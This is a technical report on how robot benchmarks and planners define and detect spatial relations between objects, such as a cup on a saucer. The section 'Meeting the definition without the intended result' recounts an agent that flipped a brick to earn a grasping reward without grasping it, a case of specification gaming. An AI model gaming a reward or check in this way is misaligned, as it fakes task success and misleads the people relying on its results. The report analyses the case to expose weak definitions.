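The iGibson documentation defines "on top of" by vertical alignment and contact. As written, it requires the lower object to be both below and above the upper one, which is presumably a slip for "below and not above". Isaac Lab Arena's On requires the upper object's outline, seen from above, to lie within the lower object's, and its bottom to rest at the lower object's top. The tool uses this rule to arrange scenes rather than to score them, but it could also serve as a test. The two rules agree on easy cases and disagree on harder ones:

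| Arrangement | Everyday "on" | Alignment and contact (iGibson) | Outline and height (Isaac Lab Arena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup standing on a table | Yes | True | True |
| Clock on a wall | Yes | False | False |
| Cup on a tablecloth: is it on the table? | Usually yes | False | Depends on the gap allowed |
| Cup balanced partly over the saucer's rim | Yes, but badly placed | True | False |

In English, "on" can describe at least three relations: a cup on a table (support), a clock on a wall (attachment) and a cloth on a table (covering). A designer can define a separate predicate for each relation. A user who says "on" will rarely notice the difference, but someone has to choose a predicate for each request. *A benchmark dataset for perceiving object spatial relationships* distinguishes these three relations, along with containment and occlusion, in images. In a matching task, 40 people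 chose between two images that showed different relations, so that computational models could be compared with human judgments.

If on(cup, table) requires the cup to touch the table, it is false when a tablecloth lies between them. Dropping the contact requirement would fix this, but a cup that a gripper held in the air above the table would then also count as on it.

Another repair is to let "on" apply through intermediate objects, so that a cup on a cloth on a table is also on the table, as in ordinary speech. But in the cup scene, a designer who wants the cup moved from the tabletop to the saucer might write on(cup, saucer) and not on(cup, table). Under this definition, the two conditions can't both hold while the saucer is on the table. A vocabulary probably needs one word for direct support and another for support through other objects.

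BEHAVIOR's adjacency check leaves out cloth because cloth has no collision mesh, the rigid surface that the lines would have to hit. A test that relies on adjacency therefore can't detect that a cup is on a cloth. A 2024 version of BEHAVIOR's code has a separate predicate, "overlaid", which works only when the cloth is on top of a rigid object. It is true if the cloth touches it and the cloth's outline, seen from above, covers enough of the object.

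The balanced cup shows that a rule may also accept too much. The cup can balance only if its centre of mass is over the saucer, so it passes a test of vertical alignment and contact. The outline rule rejects it because part of the cup extends beyond the saucer, but that rule would also reject a wide plate standing firmly on a narrow stand. Neither rule measures whether the cup will fall if somebody bumps the table, which is probably what the user cares about here.

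Something similar applies to "in". An apple at the top of a heaped fruit bowl ordinarily counts as in the bowl even if it is entirely above the rim, and the flower counts as in the vase. Anyone who carries the container away takes the contents too, but the apple under the table stays behind when someone carries the table off. A simulator could test this by moving the container a little and checking whether the object follows. This would take more computation than drawing lines, and it would also count an apple glued to the outside of the bowl as in it.

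### Meeting the definition without the intended result

Most of these definitions work because only the intended arrangement satisfies them in the scenes their designers pictured. An agent that searches or learns by trial and error isn't limited to those scenes, and the easiest way to make a predicate true may be one that nobody considered.

Popov and colleagues couldn't train an agent to stack bricks with a single reward at the end, so they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. The agent received 0.25 once it had grasped the first brick and 1 once it had stacked it. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that it could only be that high if the arm was holding it. In one version, the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. The agent learned to flip the brick over, which raised that point enough to earn the reward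 without grasping the brick.

In a later account of the case, DeepMind (2020) identifies the point as the brick's bottom face. Lifting the brick raises this face, but so does turning the brick upside down on the table. DeepMind calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming, and by then had collected about 60 examples of it from AI research.

The two other failures that Popov and colleagues report have different causes. In one, the agent grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. The predicate "grasped" was true in the intended sense, but it did not specify the kind of grasp that stacking needed. In the other, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The definitions were sound in this case, and the problem was the timing of the rewards. A planner that scores only the final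 state would avoid this problem, but it could still flip the brick.

Correcting the reference point removes the flip, but another object of the right height, such as a box on the table, could still make the predicate true. Batra and colleagues' height test for a cup on a saucer has the same weakness.

Success rates can't reveal such errors if they are calculated using the same definition. Popov and colleagues' final agents stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions, according to the box test. If they had measured grasps from the wrong reference point, they would have counted every flip as a success. A person watching the robot would notice the flip at once, and Popov and colleagues include it among the failures they show on video.

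### A goal file from BEHAVIOR

BEHAVIOR defines goals in its own language, the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language (BDDL). Each BDDL file lists the objects, the starting conditions, and the conditions for success. The language resembles PDDL, the planning language from 1998, but contains no actions, so a planner can't work from a BDDL file alone. BEHAVIOR describes BDDL as "entirely process-agnostic" because its goals specify only the simulator's final state.

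One activity happens to include this report's cup and saucer. In BEHAVIOR's *set_up_a_coffee_station_in_your_kitchen-0*, the starting and goal conditions are as follows, with shortened object names and without the lines that assign the fixtures to the kitchen and the robot to the floor:

```
(:init
    (ontop  coffee_maker  countertop)
    (ontop  bottle        shelf)
    (ontop  filter        countertop)
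    (ontop  cup           countertop)
    (ontop  saucer        countertop)
    (ontop  kettle        countertop))

(:goal (and
    (ontop  coffee_maker  countertop)
    (nextto bottle        coffee_maker)
    (ontop  filter        coffee_maker)
    (nextto saucer        coffee_maker)
    (ontop  cup           saucer)
    (nextto kettle        coffee_maker)))
```

In the original, the cup is named coffee_cup.n.01_1. The first part, coffee_cup.n.01, is an entry in WordNet, a dictionary database that separates the senses of each word. The final 1 marks the cup as the first object of its kind. The activity is number 10 in the benchmark's annual challenge, which had 100 household tasks in 2026 (BEHAVIOR, 2026).

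All six goal conditions are relational and qualitative, and they form a very partial goal. The file lists ten objects besides the robot. If "ontop" is treated as a directed relation and "nextto" as a symmetric one, this goal fixes only six of the 135 truth values that a complete goal would specify.

The first condition is already true at the start because the coffee maker begins on the countertop, but it rules out any solution that moves the coffee maker elsewhere, such as carrying it to the bottle on the shelf. The saucer and the kettle also begin on the countertop, but the file's designer included no condition that requires them to stay there.

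BEHAVIOR's *Task 10* states the same task in an English instruction that is stricter in places than the goal file. It tells the robot to set up the station on the kitchen countertop and to move the bottle from the shelf "to the counter next to the coffee maker". The goal file includes "next to the coffee maker" but doesn't mention the counter. If the simulator's test for "nextto" considers only how near two objects are, the bottle would pass even if the robot were holding it beside the coffee maker or had stood it on a nearby bread bin.

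The file also doesn't require anything to be upright. A cup upside down on the saucer satisfies ontop(cup, saucer) under either rule for "on" above. The sealed-container goal in *Physical AI* avoided this by including "upright" as a separate predicate. The file requires the paper filter to be on top of the coffee maker, where it can't be used to make coffee, but here the English instruction is just as literal.

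A file like this has an advantage over a photograph because it isn't tied to a particular kitchen. The simulator can apply it in any scene with the required fixtures, which include a shelf and a dishwasher, although the dishwasher isn't part of the goal. Only 4 of the 51 scenes that BEHAVIOR lists for the activity qualify, and the others often fail because the kitchen has no shelf. The four are a house and three restaurants, and the same six lines define success in all of them, whereas a target image would have to be taken again in each kitchen.

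The language can also leave open which object goes where. In another example from BEHAVIOR, the robot distributes four candles, four cheeses, four cookies and four bows among four gift baskets. The goal uses a construction called "forpairs" to match baskets with candles one to one, without specifying which candle goes in which basket. There are 24 ways to distribute the candles and as many for each of the other items, which makes $24^4 = 331{,}776$ acceptable distributions, of which a photograph of the finished baskets would show one.

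BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks robots by the share of goal conditions that hold at the end, whereas the block-stacking agent treated goals as all-or-nothing. If a goal can be met in several ways, the best match counts. A robot that does everything except place the cup on the saucer would therefore score five sixths on the coffee station. A robot that never moved would score at least one sixth, because the coffee maker starts in the right place, unless the scoring program discounts conditions that were true from the beginning.

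The scoring program can look up where every object is, but BEHAVIOR's *Evaluation and Rules* limits the robot to colour and depth images and its own joint readings. The robot therefore has to judge from its cameras whether the cup is on the saucer.

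## Reading relations from images

A robot's relational goal can be specified in three ways. A person can write it by hand, as BEHAVIOR's designers do. A program can extract it from a picture or demonstration of the finished scene. The goal can also consist of predicates that the system has learned from recorded demonstrations. In all three cases, the robot also has to read relations from its current view, both to plan from the ones that hold at the start and to detect when it has finished.

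### From a finished scene to a list of relations

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Robot Programming for Goal-Directed Manipulation in Cluttered Scenes*, had a robot prepare a tray. The user set the goal by laying out the tray as it should look, and a camera recorded colour and depth. Later, the robot faced the same objects in a different arrangement and worked as follows:

1. An object detector finds and labels the objects in the colour image. The system knows how many there should be. If the detector proposes four candidates for three objects, the system tries all four ways of leaving one out.
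2. For each combination, the system guesses the objects' poses. It uses stored 3D models to compute the depth image that each guess would produce, compares this with the recorded one, and makes new guesses near the best matches. It handles 625 guesses at a time over 400 rounds, which takes about 30 seconds per scene.
3. Geometric rules turn the poses into a scene graph with four predicates: "exist", "clear" (nothing is stacked on the object), "on" and "in".
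4. The system writes the relations of the starting scene and the goal scene in PDDL, and a planner searches for pick-and-place actions that lead from one to the other.
5. For each placement, the robot samples free positions that satisfy the relation and takes one that the arm can reach without a collision.

Under the rules in step 3, if an upright object's centre is more than half the object's height above the table, something else must be holding it up. The system picks the object whose top overlaps most with its underside, seen from above. The choice between "on" and "in" then depends only on whether the supporting object is convex or concave. A book lying across the rim of a bowl would be "in" the bowl, and a cup would be "in" its saucer if the saucer's model counts as concave. These odd labels do little harm when the system applies the same rules to the goal and the result, because both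 get the same label, but they could mislead a person who wanted to read or edit the goal.

To define nearness, the designer attaches an invisible region to one object and requires the other object to be inside that region. The region moves with its object and can have any shape, so the same method can express "near the plate" or "just right of the plate".

The robot set the tray correctly in all ten trials, which covered five goals with two starting scenes each. The test was small, with four to six objects per scene, including the tray, and a person inspected the chosen grasps before the robot moved. Step 2 had estimated six numbers for every object, enough to copy the layout to within measurement error. Zeng and colleagues chose to leave those numbers out of the goal because they wanted the robot to reproduce only the relations.

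*VeriGraph* (Ekpo, Levy and colleagues, 2024) replaces the 3D models and geometric rules with a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. The model, GPT-4V, receives an image, a list of permitted object names and the two relations "in" and "on", and it returns a scene graph. Without the fixed list, it might label the same surface "table" in one image and "countertop" in the next, and the two graphs would not match.

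A language model then proposes moves, and an ordinary program checks each one against the current graph. The program rejects moving a plate that still has a cup on it, for example, and returns the reason so that the language model can try again. A permitted move replaces one link in the graph with another. The plan succeeds if the final graph equals the graph of the goal picture. The goal picture only has to show a similar scene, so a user could supply a photograph of somebody else's kitchen.

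Ekpo and colleagues compared VeriGraph with VILA, a method that shows both pictures to a vision-language model and asks directly for a plan. VeriGraph succeeded in 86% of block tasks and 55% of kitchen tasks, while VILA succeeded in 27% and 5%. A program, rather than a robot, applied each plan to a correct graph of the starting scene and compared the outcome with a correct graph of the goal, so the scores covered only the relations "in" and "on". Most of VeriGraph's failures came from errors in reading the images. When given correct graphs, it found a successful plan in nearly all cases.

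### What the parser's vocabulary leaves out

In both systems the user still supplies an image, but the agent takes only relations from it. For the cup scene, a parser limited to "in" and "on" would return on(cup, saucer), on(saucer, table) and on(spoon, table). This leaves out the angle of the handle and the position of the saucer, as the user wanted. It also leaves out that the spoon lies to the right of the saucer, which somebody laying a table may have arranged on purpose. The parser can't express this because its designer fixed the vocabulary for every user and every picture.

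Ekpo and colleagues had to change the vocabulary of relations for one of their tests, which used tangrams (puzzles made of flat pieces laid edge to edge). A parser limited to "in" and "on" would record only that every piece is on the table, so any arrangement would match. They instead used links that record which side of one piece touches which side of another. With these links, VeriGraph solved 72% of the puzzles, compared with 16% for VILA.

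A parser outputs every relation it detects, so a parsed goal is complete relative to the parser's vocabulary, unlike the hand-written goal for the coffee station. This helps in the cup scene, where on(spoon, table) enters the goal although nobody thought to mention the spoon. But accidental relations enter it too. If a newspaper was on the table in the photograph, on(newspaper, table) becomes part of the goal, and a kitchen without a newspaper can never match it exactly. Showing users the parsed list and letting them delete relations would be a sensible fix. That is probably easier than writing the list, though it wouldn't help them add a relation outside the parser's vocabulary.

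### Learning the predicates

A system can also build its own vocabulary. Current methods first generate many candidate predicates and then keep the ones that help a planner.

Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EXOPREDICATOR*, using simulated tabletop tasks where some changes happen without the robot, such as a jug filling under a tap. A language model reads a recording of one or two demonstrations and suggests useful concepts in words, such as whether a jug is full, then writes each one as a short Python function that returns true or false. In the experiments, these functions read object features from the simulator, not images, so the results don't show whether the functions would work with a camera.

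Selection begins with an empty set and adds one predicate at a time. A set scores higher if it lets the planner find, with less searching, plans that resemble the successful demonstrations. The method also favours smaller sets. In a coffee-serving task, one learned set contained a single new predicate, JugFilled. Liang and colleagues tested the system on 50 new tasks per environment, with more objects and harder goals. It solved nearly all of them in three of the five environments and more than 80% in the other two.

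UniPred, the system that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, can learn from camera images. Its predicates are small neural networks, and it trains them without anyone labelling a scene as true or false. It relies on how the robot's actions should change each predicate. In a table-cleaning task, the robot has fixed skills, such as picking a toy from the table, placing it in a box and wiping the table. For each candidate predicate, a language model proposes a number $t$ for every skill: $+1$ if the skill makes the predicate true, $-1$ if it makes it false, and $0$ if it leaves it unchanged. When $t$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the network should produce these values for the images before and after the action:

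$$v_{\text{before}} = \frac{1-t}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{after}} = \frac{1+t}{2}.$$

When $t = 0$, the two values only have to be equal.

A wrong proposal makes these demands contradict each other. Suppose the predicate is meant to be "the hand is empty", and the language model correctly proposes that picking makes it false but wrongly proposes that placing leaves it unchanged. Under this proposal, the value should be 0 after the robot picks up the first toy and still 0 after it places that toy. But the value must be 1 before the second pick, when the scene is the same as after the first placement. No network can output both values for the same scene, so the error stays high. UniPred turns the error into a score and passes it to the language model, which makes another proposal.

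UniPred also selects predicates one at a time, according to whether a planner can reproduce the demonstrated plans and how much searching this takes. The candidates include combined statements such as "no toy is on the table", which must be true before the robot wipes the table. With 20 demonstrations on a real robot, the system produced a correct plan from images in 94% of trials on training tasks and 92% on new ones. In physical runs, which scored 1 point for success on the first attempt, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third, it averaged 0.78. A person choosing each action, with the same perception and skills, averaged 0.87.

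In both systems, the designers supplied the goal predicates, such as CupFilled for the coffee task, and the learned predicates help the planner use the robot's skills to reach that goal. A user could still express a goal in the learned predicates, which no person chose, by photographing the finished scene and using the trained networks to determine which predicates are true in it.

### Relations that never help the planner

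Such a vocabulary could easily lack a relation that the user cares about. Suppose a left-handed guest is coming and the user wants the cup's handle to point left. The selection methods keep a predicate only if it improves a score that depends on how well the planner can reproduce the demonstrated plans for the supplied goals. If those goals only require the cup to be on the saucer, and the robot can place the cup with the handle in any direction, the predicate "handle points left" will not improve the score, so the methods drop it even if the language model proposed it.

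In one of UniPred's tests, for example, a simulated task with satellites, the success rate was close to 100% once the system had learned four predicates. More predicates slowed learning without raising the success rate. By the planner's measure, any further predicate is wasted effort, but that measure doesn't account for what a user may later want.

With ExoPredicator, a predicate about the handle would probably not reach the selection step, because the instructions to the language model forbid predicates based on angles, distance or alignment. This rule also excludes most definitions of "next to". The agent does have some geometric predicates, such as one for a jug being above a cup, but the designers supplied those.

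This argument is weakest in its assumption about the supplied goals. If they included the direction of the handle, or if the robot turned the cup to orient its handle in the demonstrations, the predicate would help the planner and could stay in the learned vocabulary. A learned vocabulary can therefore cover a user's concerns if somebody anticipates them when choosing the training tasks, but that person could also add the predicate by hand.

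A second problem is that users may not know what a learned predicate means. UniPred gives its predicates labels such as P_toy_table_0, which show that the predicate relates a toy to a table but not how. The effects of the skills give another clue, since picking up the toy makes this predicate false. But if toys in the training data only move from the table to the hand and from there to the box, "on the table" and "neither in the hand nor in the box" are always true or false together, and training could produce either meaning. Only the second is true of a toy on the floor. If the goal is to make P_toy_table_0 false for every toy, the robot could therefore leave that toy on the floor under the first meaning but not the second. The user would have to test the network on pictures of fallen toys to find out which meaning it had learned.

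The planner can work without meaningful names. Wang and colleagues removed the names of skills and known predicates from the language model's instructions in three simulated tasks. Learning took more than three times as long, but success on new tasks was almost the same, at 91.9% compared with 92.3%. ExoPredicator's functions are easier to check because they have ordinary names and readable code.

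### How often a model judges a relation correctly

All three routes depend on the detectors. In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) measured how well vision-language models do this job. Their benchmark has 75 tasks with stacked blocks and 75 in a simulated household based on iGibson. They screened 21 openly available models, ran the full comparison on the best five, and tested three OpenAI models for reference. A template turns each predicate into a question such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and the model answers yes or no from the current image.

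Three of these models had the following accuracy in the household scenes when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Each range covers the easy, medium and hard tasks.

| Predicate | GPT-5.2 | Gemma-3 27B | InternVL3.5 38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | 86–98% | 80–87% | 66–86% |
| Inside | 67–94% | 80–95% | 56–78% |
| On top of | 84–94% | 92–94% | 54–64% |
| Next to | 52–73% | 52–63% | 29–32% |
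| Open | 53–59% | 38–54% | 40–74% |
| Reachable | 42–63% | 50–55% | 60–68% |

Merler and colleagues report that even the strongest models scored below 90% on "next to", "open" and "reachable". One smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B, reached 92% on "open" in the hard tasks when it reasoned before answering, but only 52% in the easy ones.

InternVL3.5 38B had the highest overall success rate of the 21 open models, but its answers about "next to" were right less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing with a coin. Errors this consistent suggest that the model and the simulator use different definitions of "next to", in which case a clearer question might help more than a sharper image. "Reachable" is hard because it depends on what the robot's arm can do, and a single picture from the robot's camera gives little information about that.

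Relations were much easier to judge in the block scenes than in the household ones. When InternVL3.5 38B reasoned before answering, it judged "on" correctly 98% of the time in the easy block tasks, but only 79% in the easy household tasks. The blocks differ only in colour and the camera sees the whole scene, whereas a household has many kinds of objects and the robot sees only part of the room at once.

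Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in judging nearness from real images. They tested Pix2Pred, a system in which a vision-language model judges the predicates, and gave it the correct set of predicates for cleaning a table. It produced correct plans in only 33% of trials on new tasks. When they also supplied the true answers for one relation, whether the robot was near the box, the success rate rose to 73%. UniPred's networks, trained on 20 demonstrations of the task, reached 92% without such help.

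GPT-5.2 is no longer a current model, and newer ones may do better on these questions. But Merler and colleagues found little difference between GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4.1, so general progress in models doesn't guarantee progress here.

### One error among many judgements

A robot has to judge many predicates in one task, so even 95% accuracy on each can leave a high chance of at least one error. If each judgement is correct with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, all $n$ judgements are correct with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.95$, this is 60% for ten judgements and 36% for twenty. Merler and colleagues report that one attempt at a household task can require up to 120 judgements, and that a single wrong one can prevent success.

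| Accuracy of each judgement | All 10 correct | All 20 correct | All 120 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 89% |

To get all 120 right even half the time, a detector would need an accuracy of about 99.4%.

The coffee station's goal has three "on top of" conditions and three "next to" conditions. In the hard household tasks, GPT-5.2 judged "on top of" with 94% accuracy and "next to" with 73%. At those rates, the chance of judging all six conditions correctly would be $0.94^3 \times 0.73^3$, or about 32%. Even if the robot placed everything correctly, it would be more likely than not to misjudge at least one condition. Such errors could make it stop too early or disturb a finished arrangement.

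Partial goals have an advantage here because they require fewer judgements. At 99% accuracy per judgement, a robot would judge six conditions correctly 94% of the time. A complete goal for ten objects has 135 truth values in a vocabulary like that of Akakzia and colleagues, and the robot would judge all of them correctly only 26% of the time. But this advantage applies mainly to checking the goal, because a symbolic planner also needs the state of everything that could get in the way.

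Real errors are seldom independent. If a model's average accuracy is $p$, the chance that all $n$ judgements in a scene are correct can range from $1 - n(1-p)$, or zero if that is negative, to $p$. The lower limit applies when no scene contains more than one error, and the upper limit when the judgements in each scene are either all correct or all wrong. For ten judgements at 95%, the range is 50% to 95%.

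VeriGraph's measurements suggest that this matters in practice. Ekpo and colleagues scored each model's links with F1, which falls when a model misses correct links or adds false ones, and also counted the graphs with no errors. In kitchen scenes, GPT-4V had an F1 of 0.87, and 65% of its graphs had no errors. In scenes with tableware, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher F1 of 0.90, but only 39% of its graphs had no errors. GPT-4V's errors seem to have been concentrated in a few difficult scenes, and Gemini's spread over many. The comparison is rough because the scenes were different, and it may favour GPT-4V, which drafted the reference graphs that people then corrected.

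Asking the model again doesn't necessarily help. A second picture from another angle can correct an error caused by a hidden object, but not one caused by a different definition of "next to". In one version of ViPlan, the model was reminded of its earlier answers after an action failed, but its success rate hardly changed.

### Judging relations or planning directly

A vision-language model could also skip the predicates and choose the robot's actions itself. Merler and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same tasks. In one, the model judges whether the predicates hold and a conventional planner finds the actions. The model also checks each action's preconditions beforehand and its expected effects afterwards. If a check fails, the model judges the whole scene again and the planner makes a new plan. In the other approach, the model is given the image, a description of the goal and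 the available actions, and chooses what to do next. It can also reconsider after every action.

| Role of the model | Blocks | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Judges predicates for a planner | 46% | 5% |
| Plans directly | 9% | 34% |

These are average success rates for the five selected models, over four versions of each approach. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 showed the same reversal between blocks and household.

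The results for blocks fit the accuracy figures. The models recognized the relations well, and the planner handled the order of the moves, which the models did badly on their own. In the household setting, errors in judging predicates accumulated. The planner could reach a dead end if the model judged a true precondition to be false, and the robot kept attempting an action it could not perform if the model judged a false one to be true.

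The household result is weak evidence that direct planning makes better use of images. When Merler and colleagues gave InternVL3.5 38B blank images, its success rate at planning directly fell from 16% to 4% with blocks but stayed at 24% in the household. The model could apparently work out what to do there from the written goal, the list of actions and general knowledge about homes. Both approaches also received the simulator's information about objects out of view, which a robot in a real home would lack.

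DKPROMPT, an earlier study, found a large advantage for judging predicates in five household tasks. Merler and colleagues point out that the direct planner in that study had to commit to a full plan at the start, while the predicate-judging method could replan. When both could replan, direct planning did better on household tasks. But a planner that does equally well with a blank image isn't using the camera to check its work, so it couldn't detect that the cup had missed the saucer without feedback from another source.

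## Planning toward a relation with a learned world model

The conventional planner in Merler and colleagues' tests had written rules for what each action changes. For example, placing a cup on a saucer makes on(cup, saucer) true. An agent with a learned world model has no such rules, so it has to judge from a predicted embedding whether the relation would hold.

### Maximizing the probability of the goal relations

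Huang, Conkey and Hermans (2022), in *Planning for Multi-Object Manipulation with Graph Neural Network Relational Classifiers*, built a planner that does this, RD-GNN. A depth camera records a point cloud, which is a set of points on the visible surfaces, and another program divides it into one segment per object. Three trained networks do the rest:

1. The encoder $\Phi$ turns the segmented point cloud $Z_0$ into an embedding $x_0$, with numbers for each object and each pair of objects.
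2. The dynamics network $\delta$ predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action $A_k$. An action is a whole skill, either a push or a pick-and-place, together with its parameters, such as where to put the object.
3. The classifier takes any embedding, real or predicted, and gives the probability of seven relations for every pair of objects: left, right, behind, in front, above, below and in contact.

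The planner looks for the actions that make the desired relations most probable:

$$\max_{A_0,\dots,A_{H-1}} \ \prod_{k=1}^{H} P(r_k = g_k \mid x_k), \qquad x_0=\Phi(Z_0), \quad x_{k+1}=\delta(x_k, A_k).$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $r_k$ is the set of relations after step $k$, and $g_k$ is the set of relations that should hold at that point. The search uses the same cross-entropy method that planners use with a target image, but the score is a probability instead of a latent distance. After acting, the robot can run the encoder and classifier on a new point cloud to check the result.

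In the cup scene, suppose the goal is for the cup to be above the saucer and touching it, and for the spoon to still be above the table. The planner considers four actions, and the classifier gives the following probabilities for the predicted scenes. All the numbers are invented.

| Action | Cup above saucer | Cup touching saucer | Spoon above table | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place cup centrally, arm clear of the spoon | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
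| Place cup centrally, arm brushing the spoon | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Place cup near the saucer's rim | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Push cup against the saucer's side | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The planner picks the top row. Pushing the cup scores close to zero, although two of its three relations are likely to hold, because one small factor makes the whole product small. If the goal had not mentioned the spoon, the second row would have scored higher, 0.92 to 0.89. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the relations are independent, but "above" and "touching" are clearly dependent.

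RD-GNN was trained on 39,600 random pushes and placements of blocks in a simulator, which recorded the relations before and after each action. On 300 new actions, its predictions of the resulting relations had an F1 of 0.906. Two versions that predicted object poses and calculated relations from them scored 0.319 and 0.133. A simpler network that processed each pair of objects separately scored 0.678. It identified relations in a scene after the action almost as well as RD-GNN (0.971 against 0.974), which suggests that the hard part in these block scenes was predicting what an action would do.

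The planning tests were small, with 20 simulated trials per setting and 5 on a real robot. The robot handled household objects after training only on blocks. RD-GNN planned better than the pose-based and pairwise baselines, but its success rate dropped as goals included more relations or required more steps. It could also reach the same goal in different ways, such as by taking a tower apart with either a push or a lift.

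A person had to supply the intermediate goals $g_k$. In *Latent Space Planning for Multi-Object Manipulation with Environment-Aware Relational Classifiers*, Huang, Taylor and colleagues (2023) replaced them with a search that first looks for one action to achieve all the goal relations and, if no action seems likely enough to work, splits the relations into smaller groups. Their system, eRDTransformer, also covers tables and shelves. Its predictions in these scenes had an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.795 for RD-GNN, and its plans succeeded more often in 20 simulated trials per environment, with goals of up to 17 relations. Neither system replans after an action, and both were limited to plans of at most three steps.

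### Longer plans in Points2Plans

A model that predicts several steps ahead builds on its own predictions, so its errors accumulate. *Points2Plans* (Huang, Agia and colleagues, 2024) reduces this by returning to the point cloud after every step. Its model predicts how an action changes the embedding and turns that change into a horizontal movement for each object. The program then shifts each object's points by that movement and encodes the shifted cloud again, so each step starts from objects that still have their observed shape. The model learned only from single actions, about 36,000 of them.

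A language model, GPT-4, turns the user's instruction into goal relations and a list of skills, and the planner searches for the skills' parameters. The planner rejects a sequence if a "blocking" relation is likely to prevent a skill, such as a bowl standing in front of a cup that the robot has to grasp. The robot carries out the best plan only if the product of its goal probabilities exceeds a threshold, for example 90%. An agent that takes no language instructions could receive the goal relations directly, since the system also has a slower search that tries sequences of skills without the language model.

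The main test was packing objects into a narrow cupboard, where a cup placed at the front can block the next one. In real-world trials, with ten per task, Points2Plans solved over 85% of the tasks. The next best method, which predicted the whole new embedding instead of the change, solved 50%. In simulated packing trials, Points2Plans succeeded 81% of the time and the other method 69%. When the outlines separating the objects were very inaccurate, these rates fell to 73% and 39%. Points2Plans succeeded in 50% to 69% of trials with unfamiliar cupboards, object shapes, sizes, positions or camera angles.

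### Searching over learned bits in STRIPS-WM

These planners work with relations that a designer chose and a simulator labelled. Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, describe a system that learns its own facts from photographs. Each training example consists of a picture, the number of a high-level action, and the picture afterwards. The system gets no information about which objects exist or what "action 17" means. It works as follows:

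1. A network gives each picture a short code and learns to predict the code that follows each action. Pictures with the same code count as one state, and the recorded actions link the states into a graph.
2. A constraint solver assigns a vector of bits to each state and a rule to each action. The rule specifies which bits must be on or off beforehand and which ones the action switches.
3. Another network learns to read the bits from a picture.
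4. The user supplies a start image and a goal image, and the system converts both into bits. A breadth-first search then tries all plans of one action, then of two, and so on, until it reaches the goal's bits.

In a task with three blocks, for example, one action switches bit 8 on and another switches it off, so the bit presumably records whether a block occupies a particular place. The planner works without this interpretation.

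| Task | States | Actions | Bits | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated blocks | 16 | 18 | 9 | 100% |
| Simulated dinner table | 101 | 70 | 35 | Declined for longer plans |
| Dinner table, real photographs | 71 | 64 | 35 | 100% |

Ajith and Chamzas tested 200 pairs of images for each plan length and checked the plans against a hand-built graph of the true states. Four baselines got worse quickly as plans became longer. One of them used the same kind of learned code and chose the actions whose predicted code was closest to the goal's, much like planning by latent distance. A search that followed only recorded actions did better, scoring 93.5% on the real photographs. For those photographs, the network had split 71 true states into 111, and the solver's bits merged them again.

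STRIPS-WM is relational only in a loose sense. Its bits don't refer to objects, so nothing it learns about one cup carries over to another, and the goal image sets all 35 bits, so every goal specifies the whole state. The bits also cover only the arrangements in the training data. When a simulated arm carried out the plans, the system could recover from a failed grasp by replanning from the new scene, but not from an object dropped between the table's seven designated places, because no learned state described it. In one case it needed 20 actions where 4 would have been enough, because the shorter route passed through an arrangement missing from the data.

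### No progress until the relation holds

On(cup, saucer) is false whether the cup is 40 cm or 1 cm from the saucer. A planner that scores plans only as true or false can't rank two failures, and the cross-entropy method depends on such a ranking. If one in 10,000 random hand movements would put the cup on the saucer, a round of 300 candidates has a 3% chance of containing a success. If none succeeds, the planner has no basis for choosing better candidates in the next round.

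The relational planners largely avoid this by choosing among whole skills. If the saucer covers 2% of the table, about six of 300 random cup placements will land on it. Huang, Taylor and colleagues' planner needed only two rounds of search once it had the right skill and object. But this works only if designers have already programmed pick-and-place, and an agent that controls its hand directly still needs something more gradual.

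The classifier's probability varies more gradually than a truth value. In the invented example, it was higher for a central placement than for one near the rim. It probably helps much less when the cup is clearly off the saucer, because the classifier learns to output a value near zero for all such cups, and its training doesn't reward scoring a cup 10 cm away higher than one 40 cm away. A more accurate classifier may even be less useful here if its probability changes more abruptly at the saucer's edge.

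Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, used more questions to fill this gap. Their model receives an image, a proposed sequence of actions and a question about the future, such as whether the gripper is touching the block. The score is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the desired answers:

$$V = \sum_{i} W_i \; p(\text{desired answer}_i \mid \text{image}, \text{actions}, \text{question}_i).$$

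Unlike a product, this sum gives credit to a plan that achieves only some of the desired answers. The planner also checks the answers at several points in the sequence, so a plan scores higher if it succeeds early. Starting from actions proposed by a simpler policy, the method raised average success from 14.4% to 81.6% on simulated tasks that involved reaching, pushing and separating blocks, and from 45.3% to 76.0% on reaching and stacking cubes. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the graded score. Partial credit also brings back the risk from Popov and colleagues' Lego task, that the agent collects an intermediate reward without finishing the task.

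Intermediate relations can instead serve as goals. For stacking, Berg and colleagues had the robot first make "Is the block grasped?" true and then "Is the block stacked on top of the other block?". The difficulty is finding the right steps. The search in eRDTransformer combines only relations from the goal itself, so if a book lay on the saucer, it would not consider "book on table" as a first step. Points2Plans can find such a step through its language model and blocking relations. Without the blocking relations, the language model failed to clear away objects in front of the target object. STRIPS-WM needs no measure of progress because it tries plans in order of length. That is practical with 101 states, but 35 bits allow about 34 billion combinations.

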